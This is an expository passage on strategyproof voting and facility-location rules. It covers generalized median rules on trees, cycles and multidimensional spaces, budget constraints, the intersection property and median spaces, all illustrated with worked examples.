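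*Strategy-proof Location on a Network* (Schummer and Vohra, 2001) describes these rules without nesting. If all the peaks lie on one route between two ends of the tree, an onto strategyproof rule must choose a point on that route, and it acts there like a generalized median rule on a line. A rule for the whole tree therefore contains one generalized median rule for each route between two ends. The three roads have three such routes: north–east, north–west and east–west.

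The designer can't choose these rules independently, because the routes overlap. As in Moulin's min-max formula, each group has a parameter in the north–east rule for how far it can move the clinic from the north end when everyone else opposes it. The north–west rule has similar parameters for the route to the west end.

Suppose Ana's own parameter is two kilometres from the north end in the north–east rule and four kilometres in the north–west rule. Ana reports the site at four kilometres, and Ben and Carla report the site at two. Both sites are on the north road, which belongs to both routes. The north–east rule puts the clinic at two kilometres, because Ana can't move it any further, but the north–west rule puts it at four.

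Schummer and Vohra's *consistency* condition excludes such conflicts. For these two routes, it requires each group's two parameters either to be the same point on the north road or both to lie at or beyond the junction. In general, when two routes run in the same direction along a shared stretch, the path between a group's two parameters may include at most one point of that stretch.

When the peaks don't all lie on one route, each route's rule treats a peak elsewhere as if it were at the nearest point on the route. The outcome is the one point chosen by the rule of every route passing through it. Suppose each rule is again the ordinary median, and Ana's peak is at the north end, Ben's is two kilometres up the north road and Carla's is at the west end. The north–east and north–west rules both choose Ben's peak. The east–west rule chooses the junction, since it places both Ana and Ben there.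 The junction is not the outcome, because it is also on the other two routes and their rules don't choose it. Ben's peak is the outcome because the east–west route doesn't pass through it and the other two rules both choose it.

Schummer and Vohra proved that a consistent family always gives exactly one such point, and that the rules defined this way are the only onto strategyproof rules on a tree. They assumed that people prefer whatever is nearer to their peak, while Danilov allowed any strict single-peaked ranking. Schummer and Vohra say their result for trees also holds for general single-peaked preferences, without Danilov's assumption that the rule is tops-only.

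### Extreme rules

A few simple members of this family are enough to identify single-peaked preferences. Bhattacharya and Pramanik define one *extreme rule* for each end, or *leaf*, of a tree. The rule takes the smallest connected part of the tree that contains all the peaks and chooses the point in it nearest that leaf. On a line, the two extreme rules choose the lowest and highest peaks. On the three roads, the rule for the north end chooses the northernmost peak on the north road if there is one. If all the peaks are on the east and west roads, with some on each, it chooses the junction.

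Bhattacharya and Pramanik proved that, if every option is first in some permitted ranking, a domain is single-peaked on a tree exactly when all of that tree's extreme rules are strategyproof on it. Suppose the domain includes a ranking that puts the west end first, the north end second and the junction third. This ranking is not single-peaked, because the junction lies between the two ends but is ranked below both. If one person has this ranking and everyone else reports the junction, the rule for the north end gives the junction when that person is honest. The person can get the north end, which they prefer, by reporting it as their first choice.

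The same construction works for any ranking that puts *a* above *b* even though *b* lies between the peak and *a*. Everyone else reports *b*, and the rule is the one for a leaf at *a* or beyond it. A single extreme rule is not enough for the test, because on a line, choosing the lowest peak is strategyproof as long as all voters like options less the further they are below their peak, however they rank the options above it.

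Extreme rules are efficient when preferences are single-peaked on the tree. Without that assumption, they can choose the junction even if everyone ranks it last.

### What a cycle changes

Schummer and Vohra give the example of choosing a time of day for a meeting, where the options form a circle. On a 24-hour clock, 5:00 and 17:00 both lie between midnight and 10:00, in opposite directions. Even if only the shorter route counts, three times may have no median. Midnight, 8:00 and 16:00 are each eight hours apart, and no time lies on all three of the shortest routes between them.

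Minimising total distance, which gives the median on a tree, is no longer strategyproof either. Suppose Ana wants a daily call at midnight, Ben at 10:00 and Carla at 13:00, and each prefers times closer to their ideal.

| Time of call | Total distance, honest reports | Total distance if Carla reports 15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 21 hours | 19 hours |
| 10:00 | 13 hours | 15 hours |
| Carla's reported time | 14 hours | 14 hours |

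If everyone is honest, the call is at 10:00, three hours from Carla's ideal. If she reports 15:00, the call is at 15:00, only two hours from her ideal. Misreporting helps her because moving further from Ben on a clock eventually brings her closer to Ana. On a tree, moving a report further from the outcome along the same branch never changes the outcome.

Schummer and Vohra proved that, on a network with a cycle, every onto strategyproof rule has one person whose peak it chooses whenever all the peaks are on that cycle.

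The first part of their proof shows that a group's power on a cycle is all or nothing. Suppose a group can pull the outcome part of the way along a short stretch of the cycle against everyone else's opposition. The group must then get its way entirely on the stretch just behind it, because the point it can reach lies beyond that stretch. The same is true of the next stretch back, and so on around the cycle to the original stretch, where the group must also get its way entirely. On a line, this argument would stop at the line's end. It follows that when all the peaks are on the cycle, the outcome is always one of them.

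Now suppose Ana, Ben and Carla report midnight, 8:00 and 16:00, and the rule picks midnight.

1. If Ana's ideal were 22:00, the rule would have to pick 22:00. Otherwise it would pick 8:00 or 16:00, and she would do better by reporting midnight.
2. By the same argument, the rule must follow her to 20:00 and then to 19:00, three hours from Carla's ideal.
3. Let Ben report 16:00 too. The outcome must stay at 19:00, because if it moved to 16:00, Ben would gain by this lie when his ideal is 8:00.

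So Ana wins alone against the other two on this stretch. A mirror-image argument covers the other direction, and since power is all or nothing, she wins everywhere on the clock. Schummer and Vohra extend the result to larger groups by induction.

If a network has several cycles, the same person has this power on all of them and on the paths that link them. Whenever that person's peak is in this part of the network, the rule chooses it, wherever the others' peaks are. If the peak is on a branch outside, the outcome must lie between the peak and the place where the branch joins the cycles, but the others can influence where. For example, suppose a single road leads off a ring. One strategyproof rule chooses the point on the ring nearest to Ana's peak if anyone's peak is on the ring, and otherwise chooses the peak nearest to the ring. *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location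 on Metric Graphs* (2026) restates the theorem and notes that dictatorship is the only possibility when there are no such branches.

No deterministic strategyproof rule can always minimise total distance on a network with a cycle, as *Improved Approximation Ratio for Strategyproof Facility Location on a Cycle* (2025) observes.

The impossibility can disappear when a ring has only a few options. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (2019) shows that an efficient rule can prevent people from gaining even by voting under several names on a ring with at most five options, but not on one with six or more. This result depends on which preferences count as single-peaked on a ring. Elkind and colleagues use a broader definition, which requires each person's preferences to be single-peaked on the line formed by cutting the ring at some point, and allows that point to differ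 between people. Under that definition, every onto strategyproof rule that always picks a single option is dictatorial.

### Lotteries on networks

Drawing one person at random and choosing their peak is strategyproof on any network. *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (2009) shows that, with *n* people, the expected total distance is at most 2 − 2/*n* times the minimum. In the daily call example, the expected total is 16 hours and the minimum is 13.

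In *Unanimous and strategy-proof probabilistic rules for single-peaked preference profiles on graphs*, Peters, Roy and Sadhukhan (2021) asked when other lotteries are possible. They assumed a finite set of options and let each person's ranking be single-peaked on any tree made by deleting links from the network. They required the lottery rule to be strategyproof, meaning that, for every option, lying can't raise a person's chance of getting that option or something better. They also required the rule to choose an option with certainty when everyone ranks it first.

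*Random dictatorship*, in which each person's favourite wins with a fixed probability, is the only possibility exactly when the network has no leaf. A ring has no leaf, so single-peakedness on a ring allows no more rules than Gibbard's theorem on lotteries allows with unrestricted preferences.

There are many other lotteries on a tree. The probabilities when every report is at a leaf determine the probabilities for all other reports, just as the outcomes for reports at the ends of a line determine Moulin's phantoms. If one person switches their report from one leaf to another, probability may shift only along the path between the two leaves, towards the new report.

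On a line with finitely many options, every such lottery amounts to choosing a deterministic strategyproof rule at random. Peters and colleagues found a lottery on the three-road tree for which this is false. It treats everyone alike and includes these probabilities:

| Ana, Ben and Carla report | Probabilities |
|---|---|
| north, north, east | north 70%, east 30% |
| north, east, north | north 70%, east 30% |
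| north, east, west | north 50%, east 30%, west 20% |
| north, east, east | north 50%, east 40%, junction 10% |

Suppose this lottery were a mixture of deterministic rules. A rule that picks west in the third row can't pick north in the first or east in the second, because one person's switch can move the outcome only along the route between their two reports. Such rules make up 20% of the mixture, so the 70% that pick north in the first row and the 30% that pick east in the second all belong to the other 80%. At least 20% of the mixture must therefore do both. Another 30% picks east in the first row. All these rules must also pick east in the fourth row, which differs from each of the first two only in that one person has switched from north to east. At least 50% of the mixture would then pick east in the fourth row, but the lottery picks east there only 40% of the time.

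If a network has both cycles and leaves, each person again has a fixed share of the probability. The total probability on a branch must equal the combined shares of the people whose peaks are on it, but the rule can divide that total within the branch. Suppose one road leads off a ring, and Ana, Ben and Carla have a third each. Ana's favourite place is the end of the road, while Ben and Carla prefer two different places on the ring, neither of them at the junction with the road. The rule can give Ben's and Carla's favourites a third each, and split Ana's third equally between the end of the road and the junction.

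## Several dimensions with separable preferences

The five colleagues want to set the thermostat together with the office light dimmer, which runs from 0 to 10. Each has an ideal combination of temperature and brightness.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal temperature | 18 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 26 |
| Ideal brightness | 7 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The *coordinatewise median* takes the median on each dimension separately, which here gives 21 degrees and a brightness of 6. This combination is nobody's ideal, because the person who wants 21 degrees wants a brightness of 9, and the person who wants a brightness of 6 wants 26 degrees.

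Whether honesty is still a best reply depends on how people's preferences on the two dimensions interact. Preferences are *separable* if a person's best value on one dimension does not depend on the values chosen on the others. Someone who wants a warmer office when the lights are low doesn't have separable preferences, and may have a reason to misreport. The main theorems assume separability and some form of single-peakedness, and come in two versions.

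### Two conditions on preferences

Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti (1993), in *Generalized median voter schemes and committees*, extended single-peakedness to several dimensions. A preference with peak *t* is *multidimensional single-peaked* if it ranks *b* above a different alternative *a* whenever the value of *b* on every dimension lies between those of *t* and *a*, inclusive. In two dimensions, *b* then lies in the rectangle with *t* and *a* at opposite corners. Someone whose ideal is 21 degrees and brightness 6 must prefer 22 degrees and brightness 7 to 24 degrees and brightness 9. They may rank 24 degrees and brightness 6 above or below 21 degrees and brightness 9, because neither option lies in the rectangle between their ideal and the other option.

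Barberà, Massó and Neme split this condition into two parts in their paper on maximal domains. The first is that if we fix every dimension but one, the person's preferences over the remaining dimension are single-peaked. The second, separability, is that the peak on that dimension is the same wherever we fix the others.

*Straightforward Elections, Unanimity and Phantom Voters* (Border and Jordan, 1983) uses a narrower class of preferences. These preferences are *star-shaped*, which means that satisfaction falls along every straight line leading away from the ideal. They also satisfy a stronger form of separability, under which a person's whole ranking of temperatures is the same at every brightness. A colleague might always like 21 degrees best but prefer 20 to 23 under bright lamps, which warm the desk, and 23 to 20 when the lamps are low. These preferences can be multidimensional single-peaked,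 but they aren't separable in Border and Jordan's sense.

The coordinatewise median is strategyproof under either condition. On each dimension, as on a single line, a lie can only leave the outcome unchanged or move it further from the person's peak. The outcome of reporting honestly therefore lies in the box between the person's ideal point and any outcome they could get by lying, so they prefer it.

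### One rule for each dimension

Both theorems say that the strategyproof and onto rules are exactly those that apply a separate generalized median rule to each dimension. Border and Jordan proved this when every point of *m*-dimensional space is an option. Barberà, Gul and Stacchetti proved it for finite scales, such as whole degrees and whole steps of the dimmer. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa (1998), in *Strategy-Proof Voting on Compact Ranges*, state versions of both for any *box*, a set that contains every combination of values from one interval per dimension. (If some combinations are impossible, separate medians may select one of them, which is a subject for the next section.)

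Each dimension can have its own rule. The office could use the ordinary median for the thermostat, keep the lights at a default unless all five want them brighter or all five want them dimmer, and let Ana set the radio. But it can't make the quota for brighter lights depend on the temperature, or let someone trade influence over the thermostat for more influence over the lights.

A strategyproof, tops-only rule must choose each dimension separately, because people may care about the dimensions in any proportion. Suppose Ana could change the selected brightness by changing only her reported ideal temperature. Since the rule is tops-only, her report would have the same effect if she cared a great deal about brightness and hardly at all about temperature. She would then want to submit whichever temperature led to the better brightness, even if it wasn't her true ideal, so the rule would not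 be strategyproof. Applying this argument to each person in turn shows that the brightness depends only on the brightness reports. Each dimension therefore has its own rule, which must be strategyproof because people can lie about one dimension and be honest about the rest. Moulin's theorem covers these one-dimensional rules.

It takes more work to show that the rule is tops-only. Border and Jordan start with preferences of the form

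*u*(*x*) = −Σⱼ *a*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ)²,

where *p* is the person's ideal and the positive weights *a*ⱼ measure how much they care about each dimension. They first prove that the outcome on each dimension lies between the lowest and highest peaks. If everyone has the same ideal brightness, that brightness must win, and only the temperature is left to decide.

Suppose the rule selects 21 degrees and brightness 6 for an arbitrary set of reports. People then switch, one at a time, to preferences with an ideal brightness of 6 and almost no weight on temperature. Each person could keep the old outcome by not switching, so the brightness can hardly move. Border and Jordan show that the temperature hardly moves either if the new temperature peaks and weights are chosen suitably. Everyone now agrees about brightness, so a one-dimensional rule sets the temperature based only on the temperature peaks.

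Neither of the two theorems implies the other, since a rule can gain or lose strategyproofness when the domain changes. Barberà, Massó and Serizawa nevertheless use a short argument to move from the narrower class to the wider one. Suppose everyone has preferences from Border and Jordan's class, and the outcome is *z*. Ana then switches to a multidimensional single-peaked preference with the same peak, and the outcome becomes *z*′.

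- If *z* is outside the box between Ana's peak and *z*′, some preference in the narrower class has the same peak but ranks *z*′ above *z*. A person with that preference would get *z* by being honest and *z*′ by submitting Ana's new preference.
- If *z* is inside the box, Ana's new preference ranks *z* above *z*′, and she would gain by submitting her old one.

The switch therefore can't change the outcome, and the same goes for everybody else.

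The weights in Border and Jordan's formula must be free to vary. If everyone gives all dimensions equal weight, each person prefers whichever option is nearer to their ideal point in a straight line. These *Euclidean* preferences have the same form along any pair of perpendicular axes, so the designer can take medians along any such pair. Suppose three villages want a clinic, and their positions in kilometres east and north of the first village are (0, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 6). Medians along the east–west and north–south axes put the clinic in the first village. Medians along the two diagonals put it at (3, 3), halfway between the other two. Both rules are strategyproof under Euclidean preferences, so the designer has to choose the axes, and that choice can change where the clinic goes.

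Border and Jordan also give a rule for two people with Euclidean preferences that does not break down into a separate rule for each dimension. The first person's ideal point is the tip of a wedge-shaped region, and the rule selects the point in that region nearest to the second person's ideal point.

### Choosing a set of objects

An office deciding whether to buy a coffee machine, some plants and a radio faces three yes-or-no dimensions and eight possible outcomes. Every preference on a two-point scale is single-peaked, so only separability restricts people's preferences. It requires that each person either wants the coffee machine or doesn't, whatever else the office buys, and likewise for the other objects. Nehring and Puppe, in *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice*, represent the possible purchases as the corners of a cube. One purchase lies between two others if it contains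 everything that both contain and nothing that both leave out. Preferences are separable exactly when they are single-peaked under this definition of betweenness.

Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991) proved in *Voting by Committees* that, on separable preferences, the only strategyproof rules under which every set of objects can win are those they call *voting by committees*. Under these rules, everyone lists the objects they want. Each object has its own family of winning coalitions, and the group chooses the object if its supporters form one of them. Adding people to a winning coalition must never make it a losing one. The office might require any three of the five colleagues for the coffee machine, all five for a dog, and Ana plus one other for the radio.

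If the rule is also anonymous, it is defined by a quota for each object, which is the number of people who must list the object for it to be chosen. With five people and three objects, each quota can be any whole number from one to five, so there are 125 possible rules. People list the objects they want instead of ranking every possible set of objects, which saves a good deal of effort, since ten objects form 1,024 sets.

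Separability rules out preferences such as wanting a coffee grinder only if the office also buys the coffee machine. If someone with this preference most wants both, but the machine is sure to lose, an honest vote could leave them with a useless grinder. *A maximal domain for strategy-proof and no-vetoer rules* (2014) shows that the domain of separable preferences can't be enlarged without losing every strategyproof rule that gives nobody a veto.

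### Decomposition without single-peakedness

The options on a dimension may have no natural order, as when office desks come in red, green and blue. *Separable Preferences, Strategyproofness, and Decomposability* (Le Breton and Sen, 1999) proves that even then, if preferences are strict and separable and the domain is rich enough, every strategyproof rule decomposes into a separate rule for each dimension.

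If one dimension is a choice among three colours, people may rank them in any order, and every colour can win, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to that dimension alone, so one person dictates the colour. However, different dimensions can have different dictators. For example, if each dimension is the colour of one person's desk, each person can choose the colour of their own. Le Breton and Sen characterise a rule of this type, the libertarian social choice function.

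A rule with a different dictator for each dimension is strategyproof if and only if each person's best value on one dimension doesn't depend on the values chosen on the others. Le Breton and Sen call such preferences *tops separable* and show that no larger domain allows a strategyproof rule without an overall dictator.

The theorem of Barberà, Massó and Neme implies that, with three or more people and finite scales, the coordinatewise median is strategyproof only if everyone's preferences are multidimensional single-peaked. Berga proved a related result for continuous scales in *Single-peakedness and strategy-proofness of generalized median voter schemes* (2002). There, the largest domain on which a given generalized median rule is strategyproof is again defined by a variation of single-peakedness.

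### The cost in efficiency

On a line, every onto strategyproof rule is efficient. In several dimensions, separate decisions can produce a combination that everyone would like to change.

Ana, Ben and Carla set the heating, the lighting and the music, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Ana's ideal is (1, 0, 0), Ben's is (0, 1, 0) and Carla's is (0, 0, 1). On each dimension, two of the three want 0, so the coordinatewise median is (0, 0, 0), which is at a distance of 1 from each ideal. The point (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) is √(4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) ≈ 0.82 from each, so all three prefer it to the median if their preferences are Euclidean.

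This depends on how people weigh the dimensions against one another. If each person's dissatisfaction is the sum of the deviations from their ideal in the three dimensions, then it is 1 at (0, 0, 0) and 4/3 at the compromise, so all three prefer the median. The coordinatewise median is always efficient for such preferences, because it minimises the total of everybody's deviations. But the median rule is tops-only, so it must also choose (0, 0, 0) when preferences are Euclidean, even though all three would then prefer the compromise.

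Border and Jordan give a simpler example with two people in the plane, where one sets the first coordinate and the other sets the second. If their ideal points are (2, 8) and (6, 4), the outcome is (2, 4), which is four units from each. The midpoint, (4, 6), is about 2.8 units from each.

When an odd number of people choose a point in the plane by the ordinary median, no other point is better for everybody. Let *m* be the coordinatewise median, and take any other point, say one above *m* and to its right. More than half the people have an ideal no farther right than *m*, and more than half have one no higher than *m*. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so at least one person's ideal meets both conditions. So *m* lies in the rectangle between that person's ideal and the other point, and they prefer *m*. The same argument works in every other direction. It uses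 only multidimensional single-peakedness, so it covers Euclidean preferences too.

The argument fails in three dimensions because three majorities need not have a member in common. In the example, Ben and Carla are the majority for no heating, Ana and Carla for no extra light, and Ana and Ben for no music, so nobody belongs to all three. The argument can also fail in two dimensions when the number of people is even, because two halves of a group may not overlap.

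Kim and Roush (1984) showed in *Nonmanipulability in Two Dimensions* that, under Euclidean preferences in the plane, the anonymous, continuous and strategyproof rules are phantom medians along two perpendicular axes. In *Pareto Optimality, Anonymity, and Strategy-Proofness in Location Problems*, Peters, van der Stel and Storcken (1992) also required efficiency. With an odd number of people in the plane, this leaves only the ordinary medians along a pair of perpendicular axes. With an even number, or with three or more dimensions, no rule is anonymous, efficient and strategyproof.

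The median can still be efficient in three dimensions. By the argument for the plane, it is efficient whenever each of the eight regions around it, one for each combination of directions, contains somebody's ideal. A large and varied group may well satisfy this condition, but in ten dimensions it would have to fill 1,024 regions.

### What coalitions can do

On a line, no coalition can make all its members better off by misreporting. Peleg and Sudhölter (1999), in *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness*, give an example with three yes-or-no decisions in which a coalition can. The table uses their numbers for the office purchases. Each person's satisfaction is the sum of their values for the items the office buys.

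| | Coffee machine | Plants | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | −1 | −2 |
| Ben | −1 | 4 | −2 |
| Carla | −1 | −2 | 4 |

Each object has one supporter. If everyone votes honestly and a majority decides on each object, the office buys nothing and everyone gets 0. If all three instead vote for everything, the office buys all three objects and everyone gets 1. This kind of vote trading is familiar in legislatures. The unanimous vote is also a Nash equilibrium, because no single person can overturn it.

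The trade is still fragile, because any pair can gain by going back to voting honestly together. If Ana and Ben do so while Carla keeps to the trade, the office buys the machine and the plants but not the radio, and Ana and Ben get 3 each.

Peleg and Sudhölter proved that, similarly, honest reporting is *coalition-proof* under every generalized median rule on finite scales. This means that no coalition can find a joint lie that benefits all its members and is itself stable. A joint lie is stable only if no smaller group within the coalition has a profitable and stable way to break it. This protection is weaker when people can hold one another to an agreement. In a secret ballot, Ana and Ben can desert Carla without being caught, but a show of hands or a written contract could hold them to the trade.

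### When the dimensions interact

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are setting the heating, *x*, and the humidity, *y*, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Ana's ideal is 5 on both, but she can put up with a hot room if the air is dry. Her satisfaction is

*u*(*x*, *y*) = −(*x* − 5)² − (*y* − 5)² − 1.6(*x* − 5)(*y* − 5).

The last term makes her preferences nonseparable. If the heating is at 8, her satisfaction changes with *y* at the rate −2(*y* − 5) − 4.8. This rate is zero at *y* = 2.6, so she wants a humidity of 2.6 instead of 5.

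Let Ben's ideal be (8, 2) and Carla's (9, 6). If Ana reports (5, 5), the coordinatewise median is (8, 5) and her satisfaction is −9. If she instead reports a humidity of 2.6, the outcome is (8, 2.6) and her satisfaction rises to −3.24. If the heating had ended up at 5, the honest report would have been better for her. Ana therefore has to predict the vote on heating to decide what humidity to report.

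If the group voted on the heating first and announced the result, a voter whose preferred humidity depends on the heating could answer the humidity question honestly. But her preferred heating also depends on the humidity, so she would have to predict the second vote during the first.

A designer might instead ask for full preferences and have the rule make the adjustment for her. Border and Jordan explain why this fails, using a rule under which Ana sets *x* and Ben sets *y*. Once Ben has reported *y*, Ana can obtain any *x*, so a strategyproof rule must give her the best one for that *y*. With the preferences above, it is

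*x* = 5 − 0.8(*y* − 5).

Ben's report now affects the heating as well. Suppose his ideal is (9, 5) this time and his preferences are Euclidean. If he honestly reports 5, the outcome is (5, 5), four units from his ideal. If he reports 3, the outcome is (6.6, 3), only about 3.1 units away. He would still have a reason to lie if Ana's interaction term were smaller. A small change in *y* moves *x* towards his ideal by an amount proportional to the change, while the loss from having the wrong *y* grows with the square of the change, so some small enough lie always leaves him better off.

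Their general theorem covers rules on the whole of a space with at least two dimensions. If people may have any quadratic preferences whose interaction terms stay below some limit, however small, every onto strategyproof rule is dictatorial, so the assumption of separability can't be relaxed even slightly in this way.

*Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods* (Zhou, 1991) reached the same conclusion without requiring the rule to be onto. In Zhou's theorem, the options form a convex set, and people may have any continuous and convex preferences. Convex roughly means that people like a mixture of two options at least as much as the worse of the two. If a strategyproof rule's possible outcomes span two or more dimensions, the same person always gets their favourite among them.

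The theorem allows rules whose outcomes all lie on a line. The office could agree that every extra unit of heating goes with one unit less of humidity, and vote only on the heating level. Strictly convex preferences are single-peaked along any straight line, so choosing the median of people's favourite points on that line is strategyproof, but the office can no longer choose any combination off the line.

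Sometimes a better choice of dimensions is enough. Border and Jordan point out that any quadratic preference is separable on suitable axes. Ana's satisfaction, for example, equals

−0.9(*x* + *y* − 10)² − 0.1(*x* − *y*)²,

so her best sum of heating and humidity does not depend on the difference between them. If the same is true of Ben and Carla, the three can vote on the sum and the difference instead. With the original ideals of (5, 5), (8, 2) and (9, 6), the median sum is 10 and the median difference is 3, which gives a heating level of 6.5 and a humidity of 3.5.

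This works only if one pair of axes suits everybody and the designer knows it in advance. Border and Jordan interpret the axes as a voter's perception of the issues in an election. They leave open whether dictatorship follows merely from voters having different perceptions, or only if the designer also doesn't know them. New axes can also produce impossible outcomes when the original scales have limits. On scales from 0 to 10, a sum of 18 and a difference of 8 are each possible, but together they would require a heating level of 13.

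## Linked dimensions, budgets and median spaces

Ana, Ben and Carla are dividing a budget among parks, roads and schools. Each reports an ideal division.

| | Parks | Roads | Schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Carla | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| **Median** | **0.1** | **0.1** | **0.1** |

The shares of a budget are linked because they have to add up to 1, whereas a thermostat and a dimmer can be set independently. The coordinatewise median can violate this constraint, for example by giving each of three items a tenth of the budget and leaving 70 per cent unspent.

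One repair is to multiply the three medians by the same number so that they add up to 1, which gives each item a third. But this gives people a reason to lie. Suppose Ana's true ideal is 0.7 for parks, 0.2 for roads and 0.1 for schools, and she wants to minimize the total gap between her ideal shares and the actual ones. If she is honest, the medians are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which scale up to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and her total gap is 0.45 + 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.9. If she reports 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 instead, each item gets a third and her gap falls to about 0.73.

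### When separate votes fit together

Suppose there are only two items, parks and roads, and the group may leave money unspent. Then any two shares that add up to at most 1 are possible. Each person supports every funding level for an item up to their ideal. Each item has a quota, and the group funds it at the highest level with at least that many supporters. Barberà and colleagues use an example with these proposals in their 1998 paper.

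| | Parks | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5/8 | 2/8 |
| Ben | 4/8 | 2/8 |
| Carla | 2/8 | 5/8 |
| **Quotas of 2 and 1** | **4/8** | **5/8** |
| **Quotas of 2 and 2** | **4/8** | **2/8** |

With quotas of 2 and 1, the group spends nine-eighths of its budget, although nobody proposed overspending. Quotas of 2 and 2 can never lead to overspending. At least two of the three people propose at least as much for parks as the outcome gives, and at least two do so for roads. These two groups must share a member, whose proposal therefore costs at least as much as the outcome. Since no proposal may exceed the budget, the outcome can't exceed it either.

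The same reasoning works for *m* items, *n* people and a common quota *Q*. For each item, at most *n* − *Q* people want less than the outcome gives it. If *m*(*n* − *Q*) is less than *n*, at least one person wants no less than the outcome gives on every item. Barberà and colleagues write this condition as *mQ* > (*m* − 1)*n* and show that these are the only quotas that work. With five people, a majority of three is enough for two items, but three or four items need four votes and five or more need unanimity.

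The *intersection property* extends this to any constraint and any generalized median rules. Barberà, Massó and Neme introduced it in 1997 for finite scales, and the 1998 paper covers continuous ones. Suppose the constraint rules out a combination *y*. For *y* to win, each dimension needs a group strong enough to keep the outcome from falling below *y* and a group strong enough to keep it from rising above *y*. For any choice of such groups and any finite list of feasible combinations, the property requires at least one person to conflict with every combination *z* on the list. A person conflicts with *z* if, on some dimension, *z* is below *y* and the person is in the group that keeps the outcome from falling, or *z* is above *y* and the person is in the group that keeps it from rising.

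If the property holds, *y* can't win. If it did, we could form two groups on each dimension, the people whose peaks are at or above *y* and those whose peaks are at or below it, and list everybody's peak. Somebody would then be at odds with every peak on the list, including their own, which is impossible. If the property fails, there are groups and a list such that each person is not at odds with at least one combination on the list. When everyone reports such a combination, *y* wins.

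Barberà and colleagues proved that the strategyproof and onto rules are exactly the generalized median rules that satisfy this property. They assumed that preferences are multidimensional single-peaked and that everyone's ideal is feasible, so the theorem doesn't cover a voter whose ideal spending on parks and roads exceeds the total budget.

The designer can also mix quotas. For example, a majority could decide how much each of the two items gets up to half the budget, and anything beyond that could require unanimity. Barberà and colleagues found rules without a full dictator even for feasible sets with quite irregular shapes, though some of these rules let one person decide everything inside a box and require unanimity to leave it.

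The theorem allows the group to divide the three-item budget by voting on parks and roads and giving schools whatever is left. The medians are both 0.1, so schools get 0.8 and the outcome is Carla's ideal. If parks were the leftover item, the outcome would be Ana's ideal. The rule is strategyproof and treats the three people alike, but it favours one of the items.

### Describing options by their properties

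A constraint can also be built into the description of the options. In *The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part I*, Nehring and Puppe describe each option by its properties. Every property comes with its negation, and the two form an *issue*. For a thermostat, one issue is whether the temperature is at least 21 degrees. An option lies *between* two others if it has every property those two share. Preferences are *generalized single-peaked* if a person prefers *b* to *a* whenever *b* lies between their peak and *a*.

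The choice of properties determines how restrictive single-peakedness is. If the only properties are "is x" and "is not x" for each option x, no option lies between two others. Every ranking is then single-peaked, which gives the unrestricted domain of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

*Voting by issues* extends voting by committees, described in the previous section, to linked questions. Each person votes for the properties their peak has, and each property has its own winning coalitions. The outcome is the option that has all the winning properties, if there is one.

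Nehring and Puppe proved that, on a sufficiently rich generalized single-peaked domain, a rule is strategyproof and onto if and only if it is voting by issues and always produces an option. Nobody gains by lying under such a rule. If a person's peak shares a property with the outcome of their lie, that property wins after the lie, and an honest report can only add to its support, so it wins after an honest report too. The honest outcome therefore lies between the peak and the outcome of the lie, and the person prefers it.

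But the winning properties may be incompatible. Suppose three people each favour a different one of three options, and a majority decides whether to reject each option. Each option has two votes against it, so the group rejects all three.

Nehring and Puppe call a set of properties a *critical family* if no option has all of them but removing any one makes the rest compatible. In this example, the three rejections form a critical family. Their version of the intersection property requires that any selection of winning coalitions, one for each property in a critical family, have a member in common. The properties then can't all win at once, because the peak of someone who supported every one of them would need to have them all.

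### Median spaces

Majority voting satisfies this condition when every critical family has only two properties, because any two majorities share a voter, but three may have no voter common to all of them. Nehring and Puppe proved that all critical families are pairs exactly when the options form a *median space*, in which any three options have a median, possibly one of the three, that lies between each pair of them.

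| Options | Issues | Median of three options |
|---|---|---|
| Line | Is the option at or above a given point? | The middle one |
| Tree | On which side of a given link is it? | The point where the paths between them meet |
| Grid | Is it at or above a given value on a given dimension? | The median on each dimension |
| Answers to yes-or-no questions | What is its answer to a given question? | The majority answer to each question |

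In all four cases, the median has every property that at least two of the three options have, so it lies between each pair.

A ring of six options is not a median space. Number the options from 1 to 6 around the ring, and let the properties be the six sets of three neighbouring options. Apart from the endpoints, only option 2 lies between 1 and 3, only 4 lies between 3 and 5, and only 6 lies between 5 and 1, so 1, 3 and 5 have no median. If three people have their peaks at these options, a majority votes for each of the sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {5, 6, 1}, but no option belongs to all three.

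### How much structure a good rule needs

*The Structure of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Part II* (Nehring and Puppe, 2005) uses hiring decisions to show what happens outside median spaces. Suppose the applicants are Dan, Eva and Finn.

| Number the group may hire | Possible outcomes | Strategyproof and onto rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 8 | Include a majority vote on each applicant |
| 1 to 3 | 7 | Some are anonymous, but majority votes don't always work |
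| 1 or 2 | 6 | Dictatorship only |

If a group may hire any number of three applicants, it faces three separate yes-or-no questions, and the outcomes form a median space. If it must hire at least one, majority voting can fail. For example, if three people each want to hire only one applicant and no two agree, the majority rejects all three. The group can instead hire every applicant who gets votes from at least a third of the people. Each person must vote for at least one applicant, so at least one applicant will always reach this quota.

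If the group must also turn somebody away, the six remaining outcomes form a ring: Dan, Dan and Eva, Eva, Eva and Finn, Finn, Finn and Dan. Only dictatorship is then left, for the following reason.

1. A coalition that can get Dan rejected against everyone else's opposition must also be able to get Eva hired. Otherwise the others could get Eva rejected. If the coalition wanted only Eva and the others wanted only Dan, the group would hire nobody.
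2. A coalition that can get Eva hired must also be able to get Finn rejected. Otherwise the others could get Finn hired. If the coalition wanted Dan and Eva and the others wanted Dan and Finn, the group would hire all three.
3. The same holds for every pair of applicants, so a coalition that can win one decision can win all of them.
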